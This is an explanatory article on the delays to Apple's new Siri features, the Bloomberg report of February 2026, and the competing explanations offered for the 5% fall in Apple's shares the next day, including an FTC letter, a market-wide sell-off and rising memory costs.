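# Apple's February 2026 share fall and its statement to CNBC after the Siri delay report

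## What Apple promised for Siri, and the dates it gave

In June 2024 Apple announced a much more capable version of Siri, the voice assistant on its iPhones and other devices. Over the next year and a half, it repeatedly moved or reworded the release date. On February 11, 2026, Bloomberg's *Apple’s Latest Attempt to Launch New Siri Runs Into Snags* (2026) reported that testing problems might push some of the new abilities past March. Apple's shares fell 5% the next day, and the company told the business channel CNBC that the new Siri would still arrive in 2026, as MacRumors wrote in *Apple Confirms Revamped Siri is Still Coming in 2026* (2026). Whether Apple was late by then depends on what it had promised and to whom.

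### Siri, software releases and share prices

Apple introduced Siri in 2011. A user speaks or types a request, and Siri sets a timer, places a call or looks something up. Siri later looked limited next to chatbots such as ChatGPT. Apple responded with Apple Intelligence, a set of generative AI features across its devices, including a better Siri.

Apple shows most of its new software each June at its Worldwide Developers Conference, or WWDC. The main presentation in 2024 was a recorded video. *Meet "Apple Intelligence," the iPhone maker's flavor of AI* (Axios, 2024) described it as a roadmap for the following year, which means that much of what viewers saw did not yet exist as a product. The new version of iOS, the iPhone's operating system, normally comes out in September. Apple then adds to it through smaller updates called point releases, such as 18.1 or 18.4. These can bring major features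 too. The first parts of Apple Intelligence reached iPhones with iOS 18.1 in October 2024, rather than with iOS 18 itself. Apple changed its numbering in 2025, so iOS 26 followed iOS 18. In early 2026, upcoming updates included iOS 26.4, due in March, iOS 26.5, due in May, and iOS 27, due in September.

A share's closing price is its price at the end of the day's regular trading, and "fell 5%" normally means that the closing price was 5% below the previous day's. Market value is the share price multiplied by the number of shares. *iPhone 16 Gets Generative AI, Siri Upgrade* (Silicon UK, 2024) reported that a 13% rise in Apple's shares in the summer of 2024 added around $400 billion to its market value. That implies Apple was worth about $3 trillion before the rise, so each 1% move was worth about $30 billion.

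A share index combines many share prices into one number. The S&P 500 covers about 500 large American companies, and the Nasdaq Composite covers nearly every share listed on the Nasdaq exchange, where technology companies dominate. Comparing a share with an index helps show whether it fell alone or with the rest of the market. The comparison is slightly less clear for Apple, because both indexes include Apple and give large companies more weight.

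### The three promised features

Apple (2024) announced the new Siri in a press release on June 10, the day of that year's WWDC presentation. The later argument was about three Siri features promised in that release.

One promised feature was the use of personal data. A user would be able to ask "When is Mom's flight landing?" and Siri would find the flight in the user's messages or email, check it against live tracking and give an arrival time. John Gruber later explained why this is harder than it looks in *Apple Is Delaying the ‘More Personalized Siri’ Apple Intelligence Features* (2025), on his Apple weblog Daring Fireball. Siri has to understand that the question concerns a current trip and not an old email about a flight in 2019. Then it has to look up that flight and get the answer right every time, since somebody may be relying on it while driving to the airport.

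Apple also promised that Siri would understand what was on the screen. If a friend texted a new address, the user could say "Add this address to his contact card" without naming the friend or reading out the address.

The remaining ability was to take hundreds of actions inside apps made by Apple and other companies. Apple's example of a request was "Send the photos from the barbecue on Saturday to Malia." This depends on App Intents, a system that lets Siri control functions within an app. The abilities were meant to work together, so Siri could, for example, find a podcast a friend had mentioned in a message and play it.

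Apple also promised Siri a new look, typed requests and a better understanding of stumbling speech, and it delivered those. Craig Federighi, Apple's head of software, told the Wall Street Journal's Joanna Stern that Siri had taken up about eight minutes out of a hundred in the 2024 presentation, and that Apple had shipped four minutes' worth (Stern, 2025, *Apple Execs on What Went Wrong With Siri, iOS 26 and More*). That's a fair point about proportion, but the missing features were the ones that would have made Siri a different kind of assistant.

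Apple's June 2024 press release gave no date for the three features. Apple said that Apple Intelligence would appear in a test version that fall and that "some features" would follow over the course of the next year. It was also inconsistent about whether the abilities already existed. In the main text, it wrote that Siri "will be able to" take actions across apps, but it used "can now" in a picture caption.

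### From the iPhone 16 to the Google agreement

Apple still gave no exact date for the Siri features when it began using the new software to sell phones. On September 9, Apple (2024) introduced the iPhone 16 as "built from the ground up for Apple Intelligence" and said the Siri features were among those due "later this year and in the months following". When iOS 18.1 came out on October 28, Apple (2024) said they would arrive "in the months to come".

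Apple's advertising was less careful. In one commercial, the actor Bella Ramsey sees someone familiar approaching and asks Siri for the name of the person from a meeting at a certain restaurant the month before. Siri answers at once. Hall (2025) described the ad in *Apple pulls iPhone 16 ad over Apple Intelligence mishap* when Apple withdrew it in March 2025. By then, no customer had been able to do what it showed. Gruber (2025) thought it was the only television commercial to feature the personalized Siri. The National Advertising Division, an American advertising watchdog, noted that Apple's website had listed the three Siri features under the heading "Available Now". According to BBB National Programs' *National Advertising Division Recommends Apple Discontinue or Modify Availability Claims* (2025), Apple told the watchdog that the features would miss their original timeline, and it permanently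 dropped a video demonstration, so the watchdog never ruled on the Siri claims. Consumers also sued Apple.

Apple set internal targets for releasing the Siri features but did not state them publicly. Outsiders learned of them from the press, mostly from Mark Gurman of Bloomberg. According to Gurman, whose account the Deccan Chronicle carried as *Apple Targets March 2026 for Release of Delayed Siri AI Upgrade* (2025), Apple first wanted the features ready in the fall of 2024, then moved the target to iOS 18.4 in the spring of 2025, and then to iOS 18.5 in May. The "expected" spring 2025 release was therefore an internal target, not a public date. Federighi later said that Apple had expected to finish by December 2024 or, failing that, by spring. His statement fits Gurman's sequence fairly well, which is some reason to take Gurman's later reports of internal targets seriously.

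On March 7, 2025, Apple gave up on that plan. Its spokeswoman Jacqueline Roy told Gruber in a statement that the features would take "longer than we thought" and that Apple anticipated "rolling them out in the coming year". It was unclear what "the coming year" meant. Gruber took it to mean Apple's product year, which runs from one WWDC to the next, and was confident that the features would come with the successor to iOS 18. 9to5Mac, in *Apple confirms Siri’s delayed features won’t ship until 2026* (2025), recalled that the phrase could also have meant by the end of 2025 or within twelve months.

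Apple used the phrase again at WWDC in June 2025, but in a weaker form. Federighi said in the presentation that Apple looked forward to "sharing more about it in the coming year", which did not promise a release. The public date of 2026 comes from an interview that he and Greg Joswiak, Apple's head of marketing, gave afterwards to Mark Spoonauer of Tom's Guide and Lance Ulanoff of TechRadar. Spoonauer asked whether it was okay to say 2026, and Federighi talked about the causes of the delay instead. When Spoonauer asked again, Joswiak replied, "Yeah, that's what we said, yeah."

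Federighi's explanation of the delay is also relevant to why Apple would give no date more specific than a year. In Ulanoff (2025), *This is what really happened with Siri and Apple Intelligence*, he described two designs for the new Siri. Apple had the first working before WWDC 2024 and filmed it for the presentation. After months of further work it still wasn't good enough, and in the spring of 2025 Apple moved to the second, which extended the new design to all of Siri. He told Stern that the trouble began when users went "off the beaten path", because people can ask Siri for anything and every phone holds different data. Gurman's sources said the features had failed to work properly about a third of the time.

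Apple had already missed one date and did not want to give another. Federighi said that the second design was running inside the company but was not yet at the right quality. In Spoonauer (2025), *Apple WWDC Interview*, he told the editors that Apple would announce a date "when we're ready to seed it", meaning when test versions were ready to release.

On June 12, 2025, Gurman reported that Apple had set an internal target of spring 2026 and planned to include the features in iOS 26.4. The Deccan Chronicle's headline gave the date as "March 2026", but the month was partly an inference. Apple's ".4" updates usually come out in March, as they had in 2024 and 2025, but Gurman's sources said that Apple had not set an exact date even internally and that the timing could still shift. Apple told Bloomberg that it hadn't announced exact timing and repeated the phrase "coming year".

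After that, Apple's public position barely changed. Chief executive Tim Cook told investors in July 2025 that the features would come "next year", according to BGR's *Apple Doubles Down On A Smarter Siri Coming Next Year*. On October 30 he told them that Apple was making good progress and "we expect to release it next year", according to Snell's transcript, *This is Tim* (2025). The phrase "on track", which people often remember as Cook's, was a paraphrase in MacRumors' *Apple CEO Tim Cook Says Revamped Siri on Track to Launch* (2025). The article's opening sentence also combined Cook's "next year" with an expected debut in iOS 26.4 "in March or April", so a hurried reader could easily have thought that Cook had specified spring.

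On January 12, 2026, Apple and Google announced a multi-year collaboration in which Apple would build its next generation of AI models on Google's Gemini models. Their joint statement (Google, 2026) included "a more personalized Siri coming this year". Apple Intelligence would continue to run on Apple's devices and on Private Cloud Compute, Apple's servers for requests too demanding for a phone. Apple declined to disclose the terms, but The Express Tribune, in *Apple partners with Google to power AI Siri using Gemini models* (2026), mentioned earlier reports of about $1 billion a year. Cook repeated "coming this year" to investors on January 29, thirteen days before the Bloomberg report, in the call that Snell transcribed in *This is Tim* (2026). A Morgan Stanley analyst on the call looked forward to what Apple would release "later this year".

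### Did Apple ever promise March 2026?

| What was said | Who said it | Public date or internal target |
|---|---|---|
| June 10, 2024: some Apple Intelligence features to follow "over the course of the next year" | Apple, press release | Public, but no date for the Siri features |
| September 9, 2024: "later this year and in the months following" | Apple, announcement | Public, but no fixed date |
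| October 28, 2024: "in the months to come" | Apple, press release | Public, but no fixed date |
| Fall 2024, then spring 2025 (iOS 18.4), then May 2025 (iOS 18.5) | Unnamed people, to Bloomberg | Reported internal targets |
| March 7, 2025: "in the coming year" | Jacqueline Roy, Apple spokeswoman | Public, but ambiguous |
| June 2025: 2026 | Greg Joswiak, in an interview | Public date |
| June 12, 2025: spring 2026, in iOS 26.4 | Unnamed people, to Bloomberg | Reported internal target |
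| July and October 30, 2025: "next year" | Tim Cook, to investors | Public date (2026) |
| January 12, 2026: "this year" | Apple and Google, joint statement | Public date (2026) |
| January 29, 2026: "this year" | Tim Cook, to investors | Public date (2026) |

March 2026 appears in the table only through the iOS 26.4 entry, which comes from Bloomberg's sources rather than Apple. MacRumors wrote in February 2026 that Apple had never given a timeline more specific than the year. 9to5Mac's *Apple says it is still on track to launch new Siri* (2026) also called 2026 the public timeline, and cited "many sources" for Apple's intention to release the new Siri in iOS 26.4.

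In early 2026, Apple's own statements still gave it until December 31 to release the delayed Siri features. Joswiak had explained the timing in June 2025, eight months before the Bloomberg report. The technology press covered his answer at once, and every later statement from Cook agreed with it. The best argument for an earlier deadline is Apple's statement of March 7, 2025, which promised the features in "the coming year." Apple's wording could mean the next twelve months, which would have put the deadline at March 7, 2026. On that reading, Joswiak added almost ten months in June while presenting the new date as what Apple had said all along.

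Many people were following Bloomberg's reporting instead. CNBC's Steve Kovach told viewers on February 12, "We were expecting it to launch in just a few weeks' time," as iDrop News reported in *Siri’s Massive AI Overhaul is Still Coming This Year, Apple Insists* (2026). Apple had never given them that date, but a company's share price can fall when it misses an expectation, even one it didn't set.

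## The Bloomberg report and the two trading days around it

Bloomberg published Mark Gurman's story on Wednesday, February 11, 2026, while the US stock market was open. Gurman wrote that Apple was now working to spread the new Siri features over future versions of iOS, and that some might not arrive until iOS 26.5 in May or iOS 27 in September. Apple's shares closed slightly higher that day and fell the next.

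### What Gurman's sources described

In the updated story, which The Edge Singapore republished as *Apple’s latest attempt to launch new Siri hit snags*, Gurman relied on people "familiar with the matter" who asked for anonymity because Apple's deliberations were private. He did not say how many there were or what jobs they held, though some of the details came from employees who were testing the software.

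They described basic faults. Siri sometimes processed requests wrongly or took too long, and it had particular trouble with complex requests that needed more processing time. Testers also complained about accuracy. A bug made Siri cut users off when they spoke too quickly.

Another problem was that the new Siri sometimes passed requests to OpenAI's ChatGPT even when Apple's own technology should have been able to handle them. Siri could already send some questions to ChatGPT, but relying on it unnecessarily is awkward for a product whose selling point was a more capable Siri. Unlike with a wrong answer, though, the user might still get what they asked for.

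Gurman gave no failure rate to compare with the one-third reported in 2025, so readers could not tell whether Siri had since improved a lot but still fell short, or had barely improved.

Of the three promised features, Gurman thought the use of personal data was "especially likely to slip". His example was a request to find a podcast in old text messages and play it, much like one of Apple's own examples from June 2024. He also reported that the most advanced commands for actions inside apps were running behind, such as a single request to find an image, edit it and send it to someone. The story did not list the third feature, understanding what is on the screen, among those running behind.

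Gurman also reported that in late 2025 the new Siri was so slow that people working on it believed Apple would have to delay it by months. Apple kept its March target into January anyway, and in the weeks before the story it still planned to unveil the features in February. Executives had long insisted internally that features announced in June 2024 should not slip past spring 2026. A release in iOS 26.5 would have just met that deadline, while a release in iOS 27 would have missed it by months.

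Gurman wrote that Apple's strictness about privacy may partly explain the trouble with personal data and the delay. A week earlier, Craig Federighi had told employees that when a user asks a model a question, the data must stay private. In the remarks Gurman quoted, Federighi defended this approach but did not use it to explain the delay.

The delayed features belonged to a version of Siri with a new architecture, code-named Linwood, which used Apple's own models with technology from Google's Gemini team. Apple was also developing a second Siri project, "Campo", for iOS 27. Campo was a full overhaul that would make Siri work more like a chatbot, with a more advanced custom Gemini model running on Google's servers. Apple was also testing it as a separate Siri app in which users could manage their earlier conversations. If some of the delayed features slipped to iOS 27, as Gurman wrote they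 might, they would arrive alongside this much larger change, which Apple had not yet announced.

### What Gurman inferred from the test software

Gurman inferred parts of the story from what Apple's internal test versions contained, and he qualified most of these inferences with words such as "implying" and "suggests".

Apple had recently told engineers to test the new Siri features in iOS 26.5, and internal copies of that update included a notice describing some Siri improvements. Gurman inferred that Apple may have moved the features back by at least one release. This inference is reasonable but not conclusive, because a company can test a feature in one version and still release it in an earlier one. Gurman made the same point about two unannounced features, a web search tool and custom image generation. Apple had tested both in iOS 26.4 as well as iOS 26.5, so some of the new Siri might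 still arrive in March. Neither was one of the three promised features, though, so releasing them on time would not have delivered anything Apple had advertised in 2024.

Internal versions of iOS 26.5 also had a switch that let employees turn on a "preview" of the personal-data feature. Gurman took this as a sign that Apple was considering releasing the feature to the public with a warning that it was incomplete or unreliable, as Apple does with test versions of its operating systems. The switch could equally have been there so that staff could turn off an unstable feature. Gurman wrote that Apple was "weighing the idea", which allows for that possibility.

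Gurman attributed the claim that Apple was spreading the features over several versions directly to the unnamed sources, so it did not depend on these inferences. The release schedule also supported the claim. Siegler's *Apple Cannot Be Sirious* (2026) noted that the first test version of iOS 26.4 was due in the week of February 23, a date that also came from Gurman. In Daring Fireball's *Linked List* (2026), John Gruber reasoned that features planned for iOS 26.4 should already have been in pretty good shape inside Apple, and that if they weren't, it was hard to see how they could make that release. He was also doubtful about iOS 26.5, because it would come out close to WWDC, when Apple turns to promoting its next generation of software. He recalled that Gurman's reports of a Siri delay a year earlier had proved "exactly right".

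Gurman called the situation "fluid" and warned that Apple's plans might change again. Other outlets dropped much of that caution. MacRumors' *New Siri Runs Into Problems, Features Could Be Pushed to iOS 26.5* (2026) kept the word "fluid" but said the features "won't all come" in iOS 26.4. It also said iOS 26.5 included all the features Apple had promised, whereas Gurman had mentioned only "early support" for those behind schedule. Munene's *Apple (AAPL) Stock Falls on New Timeline for Siri 2.0 and Apple*, on the technology site Analytics Insight, described May as Apple's new target for some features. 9to5Mac's *Apple reportedly pushing back Gemini-powered Siri features beyond iOS 26.4* (2026) said both of the features behind schedule should still arrive in an update to iOS 26, which Gurman had not promised.

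### When the story appeared

The online copy of Bloomberg's story is an update. It has a timestamp of 7:53 pm UTC (2:53 pm in New York) and "(1)" after the headline, Bloomberg's usual mark for a first update. In it, Gurman gave Apple's share price as of 2:52 pm and described how the shares had already moved "on the news", so the first version must have come out earlier.

The exact minute of publication is uncertain. *Apple's new Siri release delayed again* (2026), from the Chinese financial outlet Wallstreetcn, places the day's gain of more than 2% around midday and describes a quick retreat after the news. This suggests that the first version appeared in the early afternoon or shortly before. Regular trading in New York ends at 4 pm, so investors had at least 67 minutes on Wednesday to read the story and sell.

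Bloomberg seems to have changed the wording between versions. In the updated text, Apple might postpone "some features". 9to5Mac and Siegler both quoted the sentence as "at least some features", probably from the earlier version. The longer phrase could include a delay to all of them, and MacRumors read the story that way, writing that Apple could postpone "some or all" of the new features.

### The share price from Wednesday to Friday

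The daily prices below come from StatMuse, a sports and financial statistics service. Each percentage is the change from the previous close. The market was closed on Monday, February 16, for a public holiday.

| Day in February 2026 | Open | High | Low | Close | Change | Shares traded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tuesday 10 | $274.89 | $275.37 | $272.94 | $273.68 | −0.3% | 34.4 million |
| Wednesday 11 | $274.70 | $280.18 | $274.45 | $275.50 | +0.7% | 51.9 million |
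| Thursday 12 | $275.59 | $275.72 | $260.18 | $261.73 | −5.0% | 81.1 million |
| Friday 13 | $262.01 | $262.23 | $255.45 | $255.78 | −2.3% | 56.2 million |
| Tuesday 17 | $258.05 | $266.29 | $255.54 | $263.88 | +3.2% | 58.4 million |

On Wednesday the shares rose as high as $280.18, up $6.50 (2.4%) from Tuesday's close. By 2:52 pm they were at $276.71, up 1.1%. According to Wallstreetcn, the gain shrank to less than 0.6% at one point before the shares closed up about 0.7%. The closing gain was $1.82, so the shares had lost a little over 70% of their peak gain.

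Apple's shares did not fall on the day of the Bloomberg report. The headline of a short item by Molla that Sherwood News published that afternoon, *Apple stock takes a hit on report it's pushing back AI Siri*, could suggest that they did, but Molla explained in the text that the shares had only pared their gains. The 5% fall came on Thursday.

Apple's shares opened on Thursday at $275.59, nine cents above Wednesday's close of $275.50. They rose another 13 cents at most, then fell during regular trading to as low as $260.18, 5.6% below Wednesday's close. They ended the day at $261.73, down $13.77, or 5.0%. *Apple loses ₹18 lakh crore in a day amid tech selloff* (Agarwal, 2026), which summarizes a Reuters report, says this was Apple's worst day since April 2025, when President Trump's "Liberation Day" tariffs unsettled the markets.

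Trading was heavy on Thursday but not exceptional for the season. Investors traded about 81.1 million Apple shares, 56% more than on Wednesday. Munene gave the same volume, citing Apple's investor relations data. About 92 million shares had changed hands on January 30, the day after Apple reported its quarterly results, and about 91 million on February 4.

Apple's market value fell by about $202 billion on Thursday, from about $4.04 trillion to $3.84 trillion, in line with the $200 billion that Agarwal reported. This estimate is the day's loss of $13.77 a share multiplied by about 14.68 billion shares. The Motley Fool's *Apple (NASDAQ: AAPL) Share Price and News* (2026) listed a market value of $3,755 billion at Friday's closing price of $255.78, which implies that number of shares.

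Thursday's fall also turned a small gain for the year into a loss. ConvexTrade's *Apple (AAPL) in 2026*, a page of historical market data, gives $271.01 as the first price of the year. Apple was 1.7% above that on Wednesday and 3.4% below it on Thursday. MEXC's *Apple stock just suffered its worst day in 10 months*, on the website of a cryptocurrency exchange, put the loss for the year at more than 3%, and another MEXC article put it at roughly 4%. The choice of starting price could explain much of the difference, because analysts usually count from the last close of the old year rather than the first price of the new one.

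The same two articles give different closes for Thursday, $261.73 in the first and $261.82 in the second. The lower figure is better supported because StatMuse, Munene and Agarwal also give it, and the fall rounds to 5.0% either way. Sources also differ on Friday's close, but the cause is clearer. A Motley Fool page lists it as $255.98, but the page's timestamp, 7:58:59 am in eastern Australia, was 3:58:59 pm in New York, a minute before trading ended. StatMuse and Barchart, a market-data company, both give $255.78.

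StatMuse lists a close of $277.86 for February 6, while ConvexTrade's highest figure for the month is $278.12. The 26-cent difference matches Apple's quarterly dividend. Some data services subtract a dividend from all earlier prices so that the payment does not look like a loss, and others do not. The adjustment does not affect prices from February 9 onwards, so the figures for the days around the story are comparable.

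Apple's shares slipped a further 0.5% after hours on Thursday, to $260.35, according to MEXC. They opened higher on Friday, at $262.01, but closed at $255.78, 2.3% below Thursday's close, which cut Apple's market value by about $87 billion. Over the two days the shares lost $19.72, or 7.2% of Wednesday's close, and Apple lost about $290 billion in market value. The technology news site TechSpot reported the two-day fall as "nearly 7%", which is slightly too low. Friday's close was the lowest since January 26 and 5.6% below Apple's first price of the year.

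Choe (2026) reported for the Associated Press, in *AI displacement trade rocks stocks again as Wall Street searches for next*, that the S&P 500 fell 1.6% on Thursday, when there was other bad news for technology companies. The index rose 0.05% on Friday, according to Barchart, while Apple kept falling. When trading resumed on Tuesday, Apple gained 3.2%, recovering about two-fifths of what it had lost since Wednesday.

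## Competing explanations of the fall

Several factors may have contributed to Apple's 5% fall on February 12, and most news outlets named more than one. Bloomberg had reported the Siri problems the day before. A US regulator had just warned Apple about political bias in its news app. Technology shares also fell broadly that day, partly because of rising memory chip prices.

### What news outlets blamed

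CNBC's Jennifer Elias listed two possible causes in different orders in the same article. Her headline, which Cassinelli copied in *CNBC*, described Apple's worst day since April "as iPhone maker faces FTC scrutiny, reports of Siri delay". The FTC is the Federal Trade Commission, the US agency for consumer protection and competition. Her opening sentence, which MacDailyNews reproduced in *Apple says new LLM Siri is still on track to launch*, put the Siri reports first. She linked both to the fall only with "as" and "after", without quite claiming that either had caused it.

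TechSpot called the FTC letter "the latest catalyst" and Siri another factor. The German technology site heise instead said in *Apple comments on renewed Siri delay* that the Siri report started the fall and the FTC complaint "did the rest". Wallstreetcn's *AI panic spreads, tech stocks drag down US stocks again* (2026) attributed the fall to both and to the rising cost of flash memory. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Apple (AAPL) Trading 10% Below Analyst Targets After This Week’s 8% Drop* (2026) discussed memory costs first but called the Siri delay "more troubling" for investors who were counting on AI to lift Apple's growth. MacDailyNews' *Apple leads tech selloff as AI stumbles, margin fears mount* (2026) emphasized a profit warning from the network equipment maker Cisco.

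Reporters covering the whole market hardly mentioned Apple. Nazareth's account of the day for Bloomberg, *Nasdaq 100 sinks 2% as AI jitters roil Wall Street*, named neither Apple nor Siri and noted only that all the largest technology companies had fallen. Reuters' *US STOCKS-Wall Street sinks as tech rout deepens on AI angst* (2026) mentioned Apple once, but not Siri or the FTC. A market report has to explain why thousands of shares fell, which a delay to Siri can't do, though it is a little odd that Bloomberg left out a story it had broken itself.

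The order in which an outlet listed the causes is weak evidence of their relative importance. Reporters write these explanations within hours of the market close, often by matching a price move to whatever news is available.

### The case for the Siri report

Molla, in *Apple doesn’t have an AI spending problem*, compared Apple with the other large US technology companies in the "Magnificent 7" (Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Nvidia and Tesla). All seven fell on Thursday, and Apple fell the most. Investors said they were worried that technology companies were spending too much on AI, but this hardly applied to Apple. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft expected to spend about $650 billion between them in 2026, according to Reuters, while Apple's capital spending had fallen in its latest quarter. Apple had largely avoided earlier sell-offs over AI for the same reason.

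If fear of overspending had caused the day's losses, Apple should have fallen less than the others. Molla concluded that investors were worried that Apple in particular was "under-delivering" on AI. The Google agreement should have given Apple better AI without the huge expense. Another delay suggested that Apple could not deliver a finished product even with Google's technology.

Benjamin Mayo of 9to5Mac suggested that a delay of a few months might matter so much because, if the simpler features were already late, the Siri chatbot planned for iOS 27 might be late too. On this view, investors were losing confidence in all of Apple's AI plans, not just reacting to the two or six months' wait for the promised Siri features. Mayo hedged on the cause, writing that the report had "seemingly" rocked investor confidence.

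Molla's comparison is the best evidence for the Siri explanation, but it depends on overspending being investors' main fear that day. They were also worried about memory prices, which did affect Apple. She also cited a JPMorgan estimate that small investors had sold a net $539 million of Apple shares since the start of the year, more than double the figure for the next most sold company. That sum is small next to Thursday's trading, about $21 billion at the closing price, and it covers six weeks, most of them before the Siri report. Molla wrote that these investors weren't reacting to FTC letters, but she gave no evidence of what they were reacting to.

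The bigger difficulty is that investors had already seen the report on Wednesday and barely reacted. Gene Munster, managing partner of the investment firm Deepwater Asset Management, said at the time that Apple had dropped 1.2% after the story, against 0.3% for the Nasdaq (Gairola, 2026, *Gene Munster Says Apple Stock Sliding After New Siri Delay*). The 1.2% is about the difference between Wednesday's high and the price Gurman gave at 2:52 pm. Munster took the small drop as a sign of "how low of a bar" investors had set for Apple's AI. If he was right, the delay shouldn't have caused another 5% fall the next day.

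The Siri report could still explain the fall if the market's mood had changed by Thursday. Steve Sosnick of Interactive Brokers told Nazareth that investors had stopped looking for companies that would gain from AI and were now "hunting for potential losers". He also thought the market was overreacting to bad news. Sosnick wasn't talking about Apple, but a report that Apple was struggling with AI could well have hurt the shares more on Thursday than it had the afternoon before.

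Some investors may also have learned of the delay late, from their brokers. 24/7 Wall St. described a note in which the investment bank Evercore ISI expected Apple to release the features in phases and finish the overhaul in the autumn. The site did not give the note's date, so clients may not have received it before the shares fell on Thursday.

### The FTC letter

FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson, a Trump appointee, wrote to Tim Cook about Apple News, Apple's app for reading articles from many publishers. Ferguson cited reports that Apple had "systematically promoted" articles from left-wing outlets and suppressed conservative ones. The main source was the Media Research Center, a conservative group that had counted the stories Apple featured in January. According to Fox News, 440 of the 620 stories came from outlets rated as left-leaning, 180 from centrist outlets, and none from right-leaning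 ones. The group counted the Associated Press among the "leftist" outlets, according to an AP story published in Fortune, *Trump’s FTC chief says he’s not the ‘speech police’* (2026).

Ferguson conceded that the FTC had no authority to make Apple take political positions or choose news to suit an ideology. Its power is over companies that mislead or unfairly harm consumers. The FTC quoted his argument in its press release. Favoring one side could break the law if it contradicted Apple's terms of service, or if consumers reasonably expected neutrality and Apple hid the bias from them. It could also be illegal if it caused substantial harm that consumers couldn't reasonably avoid and that no benefit outweighed.

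Ferguson asked Cook to review the terms of service and "take corrective action swiftly" if Apple was not following them. He announced no investigation, fine or deadline. He also didn't say which of its terms Apple might have broken, as TagTeam's *Trump FTC wants Apple News to promote more Fox News* pointed out.

News outlets disagreed about the day of the letter because it became public twice. Ferguson posted it on X on Wednesday, February 11. The exact time is unclear, but Bloomberg Law's *Apple CEO Tim Cook Questioned by FTC Chair Over News Curation* (2026) is timestamped 10:07 pm UTC, or 5:07 pm in New York, so the post was up no later than about an hour after the market closed. Dow Jones Newswires sent the FTC's press release to investors at 10:30 am on Thursday, an hour into trading, according to Dow Jones' *FTC Release* (2026). Anyone who saw only the press release would naturally have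 dated the letter to Thursday.

The letter's timing is the best argument that it helped cause the fall. Unless Ferguson posted it well before Bloomberg noticed, Thursday was the first day investors could respond to it in regular trading. The letter was also bad news for Apple alone, so it could help explain why Apple fell more than its peers.

The threat was more political than legal. The administration was criticizing Apple even though Cook had attended Trump's second inauguration. Trump had shared a newspaper article about the study the day before the letter, as TechSpot reported. Brendan Carr, the chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, a separate regulator, publicly supported Ferguson, according to TechCrunch's *US FTC airs concerns over allegations that Apple suppresses right-wing content*. The dispute continued on February 20, when Senator Marsha Blackburn asked Cook to answer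 the same allegations by March 4, as Rabello (2026) reported in *Apple Questioned by GOP Senator on News App's Alleged Bias*. Investors remembered from the April 2025 tariffs how much a decision in Washington could cost Apple.

Even so, the letter seems unlikely to explain much of a $200 billion loss. It concerned the choice of stories in one app, and Ferguson asked for a review as the remedy. The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit compared it with the FTC's earlier warning to Google's parent, Alphabet, about Gmail's spam filter and Republican fundraising emails. Investors could therefore have recognized the letter as part of a campaign against large technology companies, with Apple as the latest target.

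### A bad day for the whole market

The S&P 500 fell 1.6% on Thursday and the Nasdaq Composite fell 2.0%. Much of the selling came from fear that AI would ruin existing businesses. A new tool from Algorhythm Holdings set off a slump in trucking and freight shares, and Reuters reported that the freight broker CH Robinson lost 14.5%. Shares in real estate services and software fell for similar reasons. A strong jobs report on Wednesday had also made investors less hopeful that the Federal Reserve would cut interest rates, and they were waiting for inflation figures on Friday.

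Cisco fell 12.3% in its worst day since May 2022. According to Wallstreetcn, it had published its quarterly results after Wednesday's close and forecast lower profit margins. Choe reported that analysts linked the forecast to memory prices.

Marc Dizard, chief investment officer at Huntington Wealth Management, told Reuters that Cisco's fall had likely encouraged investors to sell Apple, Nvidia, Broadcom and Amazon. These shares are highly liquid, so investors can sell large amounts quickly without pushing the price down too far. A fund manager who wants to cut risk quickly may sell Apple simply because it is easy to sell.

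Some moves in other markets support this. Gold fell and silver dropped 11%, though neither has much to do with Siri or Cisco. Dennis DeBusschere of 22V Research told Nazareth that he saw "a broad deleveraging", in which investors sell holdings to reduce risks taken with borrowed money. Such selling could lower Apple's share price even if investors had no new doubts about the company. But Nvidia and Amazon shares are also very easy to sell, and both fell less than Apple's.

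### Why memory prices matter to Apple

Memory prices could explain some of that difference. Every iPhone contains DRAM, which holds the data the phone is currently using, and NAND flash, which stores photos and apps. Companies building AI data centers were buying so much of both that less was left for everyone else and prices rose. When that happens, a phone maker must either accept less profit on each phone or charge more and risk losing sales.

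Higher memory costs reduce gross margin, the share of revenue left after the cost of making and delivering a product. Apple's gross margin in the last quarter of 2025 was 40.7% on products and 76.5% on services, according to 9to5Mac. At 40.7%, a product that sells for $1,000 costs $593 to make and deliver. Each extra $10 spent on memory for that product lowers its margin by one percentage point if the price stays the same.

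Investors had been worrying about memory prices for weeks. Apple's shares fell about 10% between December 2 and January 29, according to Bloomberg Law's *Apple Results to Give Clues on How Hard Memory Prices Are Biting* (2026). In a longer version of the story carried by Advisor Perspectives (2026), Bloomberg attributed the selling at least partly to memory costs and expected the problem to grow in the second half of 2026, when supply contracts would expire. AppleInsider reported that Cook told investors on January 29 that memory had had "a minimal impact" so far and would have a bit more in the next quarter. He said market prices were still rising significantly but gave no forecast beyond March.

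Cisco's results gave investors fresh evidence that memory costs were reducing profits. The Chinese computer maker Lenovo also warned that a memory shortage would put pressure on its shipments, and shares of other computer makers fell. The table shows Apple's share fall alongside figures from Reuters and Wallstreetcn.

| Company | Main products | Change on February 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Cisco | Networking equipment | −12.3% |
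| Dell | Computers and servers | −9% |
| Apple | Phones, computers and services | −5.0% |
| HP | Computers and printers | −4.5% |
| Micron | Memory chips | +0.9% |
| Western Digital | Disk drives | +3.8% |
| SanDisk | Flash storage | +5.2% |
| Seagate | Disk drives | +5.9% |

Most technology shares fell that day, including those of companies that buy memory and storage, but shares of companies that sell memory and storage rose. Memory prices explain that pattern better than general fear about AI does.

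24/7 Wall St. reported that Apple had agreed to pay the Japanese supplier Kioxia double for flash memory from the first quarter of 2026, with new prices set every quarter after that. It dated the news to mid-February without giving the day. If the news came out on Wednesday evening or Thursday, it would be a strong rival to the Siri report as an explanation for the fall.

Apple's later decisions showed that the worry was justified. Nellis and Soni reported in *Apple raises prices of MacBooks, iPads as memory costs skyrocket* that Apple raised the prices of both products on June 25 because it could no longer protect customers from memory and storage costs. Fortune (2026) put the increases at 15% to 20% for Macs and 15% to 25% for iPads, after memory and storage costs had quadrupled in a year. Apple did not change iPhone prices. In July Cook compared the situation to a "100-year flood", as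 Oreskovic (2026) reported in *Tim Cook signed off on his final Apple earnings call*. Investors in February couldn't know any of this, and a risk that later proved real didn't necessarily move the shares that Thursday.

### Timing, similar companies and profits

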